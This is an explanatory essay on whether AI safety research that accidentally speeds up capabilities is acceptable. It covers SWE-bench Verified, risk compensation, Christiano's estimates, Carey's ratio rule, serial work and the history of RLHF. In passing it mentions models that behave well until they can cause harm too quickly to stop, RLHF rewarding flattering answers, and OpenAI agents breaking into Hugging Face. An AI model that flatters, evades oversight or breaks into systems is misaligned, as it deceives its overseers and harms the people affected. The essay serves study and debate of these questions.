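# How much accidentally harmful AI safety research is acceptable, and why people disagree

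## What accidentally net-negative research is and how it does harm

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some of it also speeds up AI development or does damage in other ways, and some probably does more harm than good. Researchers disagree about how much of this the field should accept. Some think a field that does useful work must accept some harmful projects. Others think researchers should never start such projects, or should do so only under narrow conditions. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because a project's overall effect can stay unclear for years after it ends.

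A set of programming problems from OpenAI is a good example. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in its models, including the ability to act autonomously. Writing software without help is a large part of that ability, so the company wanted a reliable test of it. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and how OpenAI kept 500 of them. No one could solve some of the older problems as written, which made models look less able than they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the old set and 33.2 percent of the new one.

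The benchmark soon became a standard metric that companies reported when they released their most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, because models had seen some of the problems in training and because faulty tests rejected correct answers. For a year and a half, the benchmark gave people who watch for dangerous autonomy a better instrument, but it also gave every developer of coding models a public score to beat. OpenAI's two accounts don't measure how much that score sped up the development of better coding models, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to build them anyway.

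### Terms

Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research aims to extend them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They divide safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps people notice hazards, such as functions hidden in a model. Alignment research makes the models themselves less hazardous, for example less inclined to deceive or seek power. Systemic safety covers the organisations and society around the model. Safety research is defined by its purpose, so a project that backfires is still safety research.

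Much of the disputed work is safety-adjacent, meaning that people do it partly for safety, or justify it by safety, but it also serves other ends. Examples include evaluations such as SWE-bench Verified, methods for making models follow instructions, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs.

A capabilities externality is a side effect of safety work that makes AI more capable or more useful, or makes it arrive sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who use the term only for gains in general capabilities, explain it with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on a safety metric. Models B and C both reach the same higher score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. A more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes but may also be better at doing harm, so C's effect on overall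 safety is less clear than B's.

Research is net-negative if it does more harm than good compared with what would have happened without it. Its counterfactual effect is the difference it makes given what others would have done in its absence. If another group would have published the same method a month later, the first group's main effect is to bring both the benefit and the harm forward by a month.

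### Three distinctions

People who call a project net-negative may mean that it was a bad bet or that it turned out badly. People usually judge a bet by its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, estimated before the result is known. Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of lowering risk by one unit and a 20 percent chance of raising it by two. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units of risk reduction, so it is worth doing by this measure. A field that ran a hundred independent projects like this should expect about twenty to do harm, even if nobody misjudged the odds. Those twenty are much easier to defend than projects that looked harmful from the start. A person's tolerance threshold is the highest probability of net harm at which they would still go ahead. Someone with a threshold of 10 percent would turn this project down despite its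 positive expected value.

Some people inside the field put the probability of harm far above 20 percent. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who thinks the odds that AI safety work does good are worse than 51 to 49 and get closer to 50-50 as one learns of more considerations. He is still excited to work on it. The post puts the probability that AI safety has been net positive so far at about 60 percent, an estimate it treats as easily changed by new arguments.

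Research can also have a harmful side effect without being net-negative overall. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. An appendix concedes that better modelling of human ratings may lead to further gains in capabilities and so hasten existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently cuts short humanity's prospects. The paper also expresses the hope that the work will help with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. The concession shows that the side effect is plausible, but whether the paper did more harm than good depends on how much it helped, how much it sped up capabilities and what other groups would have published. A project can also do net harm without advancing capabilities, for instance by convincing people that a dangerous system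 is safe.

It also matters whether someone advances capabilities on purpose or as a by-product. A company training a larger model to sell looks for whatever raises performance most. A safety team whose method happens to raise performance has a different goal, and it can often choose a variant with a smaller side effect. Some researchers advance capabilities on purpose for the sake of safety, to have stronger models to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject that reasoning, arguing that many neglected safety problems need no such advance and that the rest of the field will supply stronger models anyway. The word "accidental" fits by-products best, and it fits deliberate advances made for safety only in the sense that the researcher meant to reduce risk and failed.

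### How safety research does harm

Safety research can do harm most directly by speeding up capabilities. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines (estimates of how long it will take AI to reach a given dangerous or transformative level). His reason is that when researchers find a better way to make a model do what people want, companies use it almost at once. Products that do what customers ask ship sooner, and better internal tools help the companies' own developers build the next model faster. A coding assistant that does what its user intends will also do so for a user who is building something unsafe. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a similar example from research on truthfulness. A researcher can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which improves its general capabilities,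 or by working on honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right), which improves them less.

Earlier arrival of advanced AI is harmful if safety research needs the lost time. Some of that research is serial work, whose steps must follow one another, so adding people does not shorten it much.

Critch bases his claims on about fifteen years of watching debates on existential risk, and he supports them with examples rather than measurements. The effect could be real but tiny, since companies already spend billions on capabilities. He also denies that faster progress is always more dangerous. An overhang is capability that existing models or hardware could support but that nobody has yet drawn out. If computing power builds up while progress is delayed, a later breakthrough could use all of it at once, and that sudden jump could be worse than an earlier, more gradual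 arrival. Critch does not conclude that people should stop doing safety research. In the comments under *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he restates his key claim that without a model of how people will use the results, nobody can adequately check whether a purely technical line of research will help or hinder human flourishing.

Safety work can also draw talent, money and attention into AI companies. Training programmes produce skilled people who may go on to build models, and warnings that AI could become immensely powerful reach investors as well as regulators. In the case that *A brief list* calls the most infamous, AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. This is good evidence that safety work can have this effect, but weak evidence of how much harm resulted. Counting the foundings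 as a net harm requires assuming that other founders would not have filled the gap soon afterwards, or would have filled it with more cautious companies, and neither assumption can be tested.

Partial fixes can do subtler harm. David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes a "ditch of danger" in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody gains by deploying a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and the temptation to deploy it becomes very strong, even though its makers still don't know how it works and can't trust it. The company that deploys it keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk. For example, no firm would buy an accounting agent that botches one payment in ten. If researchers cut the failures to one in a hundred thousand, firms would give the agent access to their bank accounts, where one of the remaining failures could ruin someone.

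This mechanism is related to what economists call risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to companies competing to build a risky technology. Each company chooses how much safety to trade for performance. A safety breakthrough lets it keep the same performance at lower risk or increase performance at the same risk, and a company that fears its rivals uses some of the gain for performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the interactive version, explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit this way. But a breakthrough always lowers the risk from a company whose performance is already so high that raising it further is prohibitively expensive. Small safety advances may therefore do the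 most good among companies that care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance to the limit.

The model can show total risk rising after a breakthrough, but only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In a newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. If they devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe is 75.0 percent. A rule forcing every company to devote 25 percent lowers it to 53.6 percent, even though the companies keep racing. A shared rule on how much computing power goes into capability research would lower it to 4.1 percent. Gan takes the 75 percent from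 another group's worked example, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. Competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough, but neither model gives much reason to expect extra safety work to raise total risk.

Outside AI, the evidence for risk compensation is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund from 2000, which found the effect in some settings but not in others. The effect depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour and how much control they had over the situation. An AI company seems to meet all four conditions, because it knows about the measure, can test how well it works, has rivals to beat and sets its own release dates. But nearly all the research is about personal injury and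 health, so it is only weak evidence about companies.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, push the worry about partial fixes as far as it will go. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher and will not stop her falling, so anyone who hands it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has the same shape:

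1. A serious safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure to a time when AI is more powerful.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Others accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage. Holists consider the whole course of events, including what people learn from the first failure and the good that AI does in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues find all three inadequate. Against the optimists, they argue that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that each step toward near-perfection is harder than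 the last, while destruction requires no precision.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on how certain failure is. If safety work has even a moderate chance of preventing the fall permanently, that chance counts in its favour, and the later fall has to be worse by enough to outweigh it. If failure is nearly certain, the argument is hard to reject, which is one reason people who expect alignment to fail criticise partial fixes much more harshly than people who expect it to succeed.

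Research can also give false assurance. A developer's safety case is its argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it often relies on test results. Results on OpenAI's coding benchmarks have been wrong in both directions. The original SWE-bench understated what models could do, and in a test for dangerous autonomy that error would make a model look safer than it is. Later, after the problems had appeared in models' training data, scores on SWE-bench Verified overstated progress. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. It adds that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

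In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika answered this worry by arguing that many companies had no credible safety effort, so there was little false confidence to create. That answer is weaker now, at least for a company like OpenAI that ties its deployment decisions to such tests. A better reply is that without benchmarks, even flawed ones, companies would have judged their models on anecdote and intuition, where errors are harder to find. In this case OpenAI audited the tests and published the faults itself.

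Safety research can also do harm when companies adopt its recommendations unevenly. Safeguards take time and computing power, and where no law requires them, only cautious companies adopt them. Each new safeguard that researchers recommend slows those companies a little more. A lead attracts investment, and stronger models help to build their successors, so a small gap may widen until the most reckless company is ahead. On this account, when regulation is weak, good safety research could give reckless companies more power than they would have had if less research had been done.

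Events so far give some reason to doubt this mechanism. *A brief list* leaves it out of its main list and calls it "somewhat falsified", because Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution, has taken the lead. One company's success over a short period shows that a company can be cautious without losing its place, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. The argument also assumes that safeguards are expensive. Research that makes them cheaper works in the opposite direction, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list lower costs among the things that make developers more likely to include safety features. Rivals also don't have to speed up when one company holds back. In Gan's model they slow down too, but by less, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

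Finally, safety research can do harm by enabling misuse. A model that reliably does what its controller wants will do so for a controller with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the methods that keep a model from giving dangerous answers can also be used to censor politically unwelcome ones. It still opposes a halt to alignment research, because poorly aligned models already harm people and would do far more damage as they gain autonomy. The researcher contributes to this kind of harm by accident, but someone else has to choose to misuse the model, so laws and access controls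 could still prevent it.

### The range of expert opinion

Informed opinion varies widely on how far these channels should restrain people. The best single record of that range is *Anonymous advice*, which Hilton (2023) compiled for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that also advances AI capabilities. It chose those it considered best informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their answers in full, lightly edited and without names.

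The collection shows which positions thoughtful people hold, but not how common each one is, because the organisation chose the sample for its spread and half of those it asked did not answer. The question was also about jobs, some of which advance capabilities on purpose, so the replies do not directly show what people think of safety research with side effects. The replies are also more than three years old, and 80,000 Hours became more concerned about such jobs soon after they were given. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024) explains that events since June 2023 had led it to revise its advice.

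Expert 5 is the most opposed and considers it unacceptable, on any moral view, to publish capabilities advances or to get others excited about entering the field. Expert 3 advises against advancing capabilities at all, and advises strict secrecy where it can't be avoided. Expert 7 would allow some such research for a big enough payoff but is sceptical by default. Expert 4 sees considerations of similar weight on both sides. Expert 2 would go ahead, without high confidence, with safety work that is closely tied to capabilities. Expert 10 thinks faster capabilities are bad, other things equal, but that people concerned about AI risk worry about them too much. Expert 8 considers the line between safety and capabilities so fuzzy that it often should not guide action, but still warns that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of a later problem or encourages a company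 to deploy a model that it would otherwise have considered too risky.

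## Weighing a gain in safety against a gain in capabilities

Much of this disagreement is about how much safety research speeds up AI and how much harm the lost time does. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, has roughly estimated both. He estimates that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He gave this figure in a comment under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, during an argument about whether safety researchers should try to minimize their effect on capabilities.

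Christiano argues that adding 10 percent more people who are trying to speed AI up would probably speed up progress by only about 3 percent, because researchers crowd each other and so much depends on computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed AI up, so their effect should be smaller still. He calls this a rough argument and says people should look at the facts of each case.

If progress is 1 percent faster, ten years of it takes about five weeks less (10 − 10/1.01 ≈ 0.1 years). In return, a tenth of the field does safety work for ten years. That is a bad trade only if most of the work is close to useless or those five weeks are extraordinarily valuable.

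### One person's share

Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours collection estimates how much one person's work on capabilities would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field. If progress rose in proportion, ten years of one person's work would bring AGI forward by about 15 hours. With Christiano's allowance for crowding, it would be four or five hours.

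This is an average, and Expert 9 points out that talent is extremely concentrated, with top researchers and engineers accounting for large amounts of progress on their own. Expert 11 considers someone whose insight brings AGI six months closer. A researcher with a 1 in 300 chance of such an insight brings AGI another 15 hours closer in expectation, as much as the average person does in a decade. Expert 8 says the argument doesn't cover large companies or funders, whose choices affect many people at once.

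Some of Christiano's critics think safety researchers are unusual in this way. These researchers were picturing very capable AI years before most of the field, which may have helped them find better ideas, such as human feedback. Christiano answers that the field overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thinks that when people worried about safety did speed up AI, they did it mostly on purpose, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. If he is right, the largest accelerations came from deliberate efforts to advance capabilities and are weak evidence about the side effects of ordinary safety projects.

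### Three factors

Christiano sets out a fuller version of the estimate in a comment under Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by an AI safety company that takes the opposite view. He uses three factors:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He puts it at 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much each of them speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. He puts it at 10 percent.
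- C is how many months of safety research it would take to make up for one month of faster capabilities. He puts it at 10.

A month of work by safety researchers advances safety research by a month and capabilities by A × B months. Each month of capabilities progress does enough harm to cancel the benefit of C months of safety research. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit, or between 1 and 10 percent of it. Christiano's own estimate is closer to 1 percent. He thinks that capabilities research accounts for less than 30 percent of what shortens timelines, and that the rest comes from things like better hardware, experience with products and a growing workforce.

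He thinks many people in AI safety would put B at about 1, or even at 10 for good alignment work. With C fixed at 10, the harm as a share of the benefit looks like this:

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Above 100 percent, the side effects do more harm than the research does good. People who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about B, which nobody in the exchange measured. A sensible value for B also varies a lot between projects. A better training method might have a B well above 1, while a study of how models fail might have one near zero.

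C is even harder to estimate. A lost month means a month less of safety research and of everything else that might reduce the risk, such as lawmaking and public debate. In setting C at 10, Christiano assumes that safety research is about a tenth of the useful preparation going on. He expects C to rise as the rest of the world starts to respond to AI, so the same side effect would do more harm in a year of intense preparation than in a year when few people were paying attention.

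The formula also assumes that a month of safety research produces a month of progress. If most of the research doesn't help, and a month of it produces only a tenth of a month of progress, every number in the table becomes ten times larger. Christiano suspects that many critics really believe most of the research doesn't help. In that case, their main complaint should be that the work is useless, since it would waste effort even without side effects.

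Avoiding side effects has drawbacks too. Suppose safety researchers gave up 30 percent of possible topics because work on them might advance capabilities. Christiano expects they would lose much more than 30 percent of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics and get diminishing returns. He guesses that the loss would be at least twice as bad as an even cut across the field.

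### The ratio rule

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that needs fewer estimates. In his model, each researcher adds to both safety and capabilities, and AI turns out well if the ratio of the world's total safety work to its total capabilities work is high enough. Nobody knows what ratio is required, but if people spread their uncertainty about it evenly over a logarithmic scale, every increase in the actual ratio raises the chance of a good outcome.

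Let S and K be the world's totals for safety and capabilities, and let s and k be what one project adds. The project raises the ratio of safety to capabilities if (S + s)/(K + k) > S/K, which simplifies to s/k > S/K. A project therefore helps if its own ratio is higher than the world's. If 3 percent of the world's AI work goes into safety, a project that is half safety and half capabilities raises the ratio, and so does one that is only 4 percent safety. Carey concludes that a typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety. He makes exceptions for research that might open up a dangerous new approach or set off a wider trend.

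One objection is that the average participant may do a lot of damage, in which case someone who does slightly less has not done any good.

This objection partly misreads the rule, which compares doing the project with not doing it. The rule uses the world's average to estimate how much safety work is lost when AGI arrives sooner. A project that brings AGI a month closer removes a month of everyone else's safety work, so it is worthwhile if it contributes more to safety than that month would have. But the objection does hold if safety work doesn't simply add up. The world could have a hundred safety researchers for every capabilities researcher and still fail if none of them had a workable plan in time. Beating the average is also a weak test for anyone who could have chosen an equally useful project with no side effects.

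One reply to Carey suggested a stricter benchmark, the world's ratio over the whole period up to AGI, with most weight on the futures in which the project could make a difference. A project that speeds up AGI removes time from the end of that period. If the world is putting 30 percent of its effort into safety by then, bringing AGI a month closer loses a month of that larger effort. A project that is 20 percent safety is well above today's 3 percent but below 30 percent, while the half-and-half project is above both.

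Christiano rejects maximising the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress, because a project with no side effects would then rank highest however little it achieved. He would rather have 10 units of safety with 1 unit of capabilities than 1 unit of safety with none, where a unit is what a given amount of labour produces. He proposes valuing a project at its safety progress minus X times its capabilities progress, where X is the harm from a unit of capabilities relative to the benefit from a unit of safety. The larger project is then better whenever X is below 9 (10 − X > 1). The person he was replying to, in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, accepted the ratio as the underlying goal but wanted researchers to follow a stricter rule in practice, because uncertainty, competition and wishful thinking would distort anyone's estimate of it.

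### Whether small gains compound

In all these calculations, a five-week acceleration counts as five weeks lost. But Conjecture argues that small gains made early have much larger effects later. Its post illustrates this with an exponential curve of progress and a line marking the first lethal AI. Raising the curve slightly at the start makes it reach the line much sooner. Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution as marginal, the contributions would quickly add up. Christiano's estimate already includes this effect because it covers the whole safety field.

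Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the "small" increase in the drawing equals everything the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining. He also denied that compounding matters if growth is exponential. He wrote in a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that "exponentials are memoryless", so if someone moves the curve to where it would have been a year from now, every later milestone comes exactly one year earlier. The time lost to a discovery is therefore the time everyone else would have taken to make the same progress now.

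Conjecture answered with an example about money. Suppose a discovery brings in an extra 2 billion dollars of investment, and investment grows by 20 percent a year. After ten years, the extra 2 billion has grown to about 12.4 billion. But if total investment was 50 billion at the start, the extra 2 billion put the field about 11 weeks ahead of where it would have been. Ten years later, the total is 322 billion instead of 310 billion, and the field is still 11 weeks ahead. The time available for safety work depends on the gap in time, which stays the same while the gap in dollars grows.

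Neither side calculated how much sooner a small gain in capability would bring the dangerous threshold under different kinds of growth. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from their exchange. Suppose first that capability doubles every year and that a discovery raises it once by 1 percent. The threshold then arrives log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.0144 years sooner, or about 5 days, whether the discovery comes ten years before it or one year before.

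Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with capability, as it might if AI systems helped to build their successors. If x is the level of capability, then dx/dt = ax² for some constant a, and x grows without limit as a definite date approaches. The time left until that date is 1/(ax), so raising x by 1 percent divides the time left by 1.01. This brings the date about 36 days closer if ten years are left, and about 4 days closer if one year is left.

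On this model, a 1 percent gain in capability shortens the remaining time much more if it comes early, because the field is moving slowly then. With ten years left, the whole field needs about 36 days to raise capability by 1 percent, and with one year left it needs about 4. Shah's method therefore gives the right answer under hyperbolic growth too, even though the larger effect of early gains seems to support Conjecture. The method works whenever the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, because a discovery then saves the time the field would otherwise have taken to make the same gain. Most safety projects could also raise the whole field's capability by only far less than 1 percent.

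Shah's method fails when the pace of progress depends on something besides the current level of capabilities. An impressive product can attract money that the same capability would not have attracted in a laboratory, as people often say of ChatGPT. The loss of time is then larger than the method suggests. The loss is smaller if progress has to wait for data centres and trained engineers, which take years whatever anyone discovers.

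Christiano expects it to be smaller. In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he argues that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year, because slower processes such as investment and training people would not keep up. He also thinks a year close to the dangerous period is worth more than a year now, since researchers will have more relevant systems to study and governments will be paying attention. If the world loses one year now, gets half a year back later, and later years are twice as valuable, the loss and gain cancel out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0).

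In 2023 he guessed that faster progress had switched from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, though he thought he might later decide that it had still been helpful in 2023. Conjecture agreed that there was such a point but put it around GPT-2. It also denied that the field was bound to build ever-larger general language models. If that path was avoidable, speeding it up did more than make the same models arrive sooner, and the loss can't be measured in days or weeks.

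A researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, described unpublished work on AI and other technologies in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If so, a head start would last without growing, as Shah expects, and without shrinking, as Christiano expects. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, nobody had run rigorous statistics on it, and most of its trends were exponential to begin with.

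Individual cases are also hard to judge. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Conjecture says that for a few years only a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique, and that its obscurity drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the technique spread once models were good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He also doubted that training models to reason this way had brought any significant gain. Developers have since built families of reasoning models around the idea, so he seems to have underrated it. He could still be right that the delay mattered little, because weaker models gained little from the technique.

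### Serial work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about existential risk from AI, objects to trading units of safety against units of capabilities at all. He thinks the two sides often involve different kinds of work. A project may add safety research that many people could do at once, while using up the time needed for work that must be done in sequence.

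He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away and a project brings it forward by two years, there is no longer enough time to solve those four problems, so alignment fails even if the project completes the other 900 person-years of work.

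Soares expects theoretical work to be the most serial. He compares it to general relativity, where someone had to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and he thinks a field may need a new generation of researchers before it can drop a bad framing. Observing how current models behave is easier to divide among researchers. He is therefore more tolerant of side effects from basic theory about agents and goals than of those from most current alignment research, provided that researchers don't publish large advances that would shorten timelines.

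Many people expect serial problems to become easier once there is an AGI to study. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours collection agrees but still thinks that speeding up capabilities wastes time. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI and 10 years with one, and that humanity has only five years after the first AGI before someone destroys the world. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they have to solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years at the slower rate. If AGI arrives in nine years, they won't finish in time.

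The argument is valid, but the toy model makes the loss look more certain than it is. Two years change the outcome only because the model puts AGI 26 years away. If AGI were 40 years away, there would be time to spare, and if it were ten years away, alignment would fail with or without the project. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 50 years and that safety needs 25. Bringing every possible date forward by two years lowers the chance of having enough time from 50 to 46 percent. Bringing it forward by five weeks, as in Christiano's estimate, lowers the chance to 49.8 percent.

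So even if serial work is the bottleneck, side effects as small as Christiano's do little damage. The argument mainly reduces the expected benefit of doing parallel work now. If other people will do that work anyway once AGI is close and the subject is urgent, doing it now gains very little, and even a small loss of time may not be worth it. Christiano disputes the premise and says that Soares gives no real evidence that alignment is more serial than capabilities research. The historical examples show that some important ideas took one person years to develop, but not that alignment depends on such ideas, and neither side can test that in advance.

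### Work that companies would have funded anyway

Another argument for discounting side effects is that someone else would soon have made the same advance in capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano making this argument about RLHF. He says that as the method became more useful, other people became more certain to develop it. Conjecture replies that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one group may not occur to another for years.

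The same reasoning can also be applied to the benefits. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products safer, since accidents damage their reputation and invite lawsuits and regulation. In a simple model, a company spends money on safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outside researcher or a charity then does some of that commercially useful safety work, the company no longer has to pay for it. The total amount of safety work stays about the same, and the company has more money to spend on capabilities.

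On this view, a project that trains models not to take harmful actions may do almost no good, because the company would have paid for it anyway. It may even do slight harm by saving the company money, and a free public method could save every developer money. The savings are small, since companies spend far less on safety than on capabilities. The argument doesn't apply to work that reduces existential risk without helping to sell products, because no company would have paid for it.

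If a company was about to do the same work, though, the project adds less to both capabilities and safety than it seems to. It can still be worthwhile if the researcher does the work better than the company would have. For example, a researcher who cares about existential risk may look for the cause of a problem when a commercial team would settle for improving the test score.

Displacement can also work through public alarm. Companies and governments spend more on safety after accidents and relax when accidents become rarer, so research that prevents small accidents may replace effort that those accidents would have prompted. This concern became more pressing after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and companies suddenly had stronger reasons to invest in safety and security. Preventing a larger but survivable accident could even do harm if that accident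 would have led to a treaty or a strict law.

That last step holds only if the accident is survivable, governments respond well, and the safety work would be of little use later, when AI systems are capable enough for a failure to be fatal. The same reasoning could also defend letting almost any preventable harm happen, because it might teach someone a lesson. The argument is more persuasive as advice about how to spend additional money. It favours research that companies have no reason to fund, such as ways of checking that countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

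## The dispute over RLHF

Critics of AI safety research often bring up RLHF, and a central question there is also whether someone else would have done the work anyway. In 2024 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described the complaint that a method from safety research made chatbots far more useful and so enabled the "ChatGPT moment", when the public and investors suddenly noticed language models. The case is unusually well documented because Christiano defended his part in it in January 2023, then argued with a critic until both had given numerical estimates of the damage.

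### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At that stage it simply continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers can then train it further on good answers that people have written. This is supervised training, and the model learns by imitation. RLHF usually comes after it and has three steps:

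1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores two points higher, it wins about 88 percent of the time.
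3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores go up. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model drifts far from where it started, because training can otherwise push it towards strange answers that the reward model overrates.

RLHF only requires people to recognise a better answer, which is often easier than writing one, and the reward model can score far more answers than people could read. But the training rewards whatever people rate highly, which can include mistaken or flattering answers.

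### From safety project to product

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano explains why he worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model on people's judgments of its actions, perhaps made with help from other AI systems. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly fail entirely, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

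He was more interested in methods that might fix these problems. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for much more mundane reasons, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. The more ambitious methods that interested him also learned from expensive feedback, so nobody could build them until training on it was practical.

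Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using computer-generated feedback for the first test, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. The project was surprisingly successful. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019.

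When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and Christiano left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

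### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence eight weeks after the release. He first argues that researchers have to try basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. With a working system, researchers can check their predictions about how it will fail, and by building it they learn how to turn theory into something that runs. Debate and similar methods also use many of the same components. He thinks that if the field avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful, it might have to avoid engineering altogether, and would then struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

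In the comments, he said the objection to this claim he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on GPT-3 and only started working later. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. On this objection, safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models. This is a large concession, because if RLHF was valuable mainly as a step towards better methods, and those methods were years away, much of the benefit of having it early disappears.

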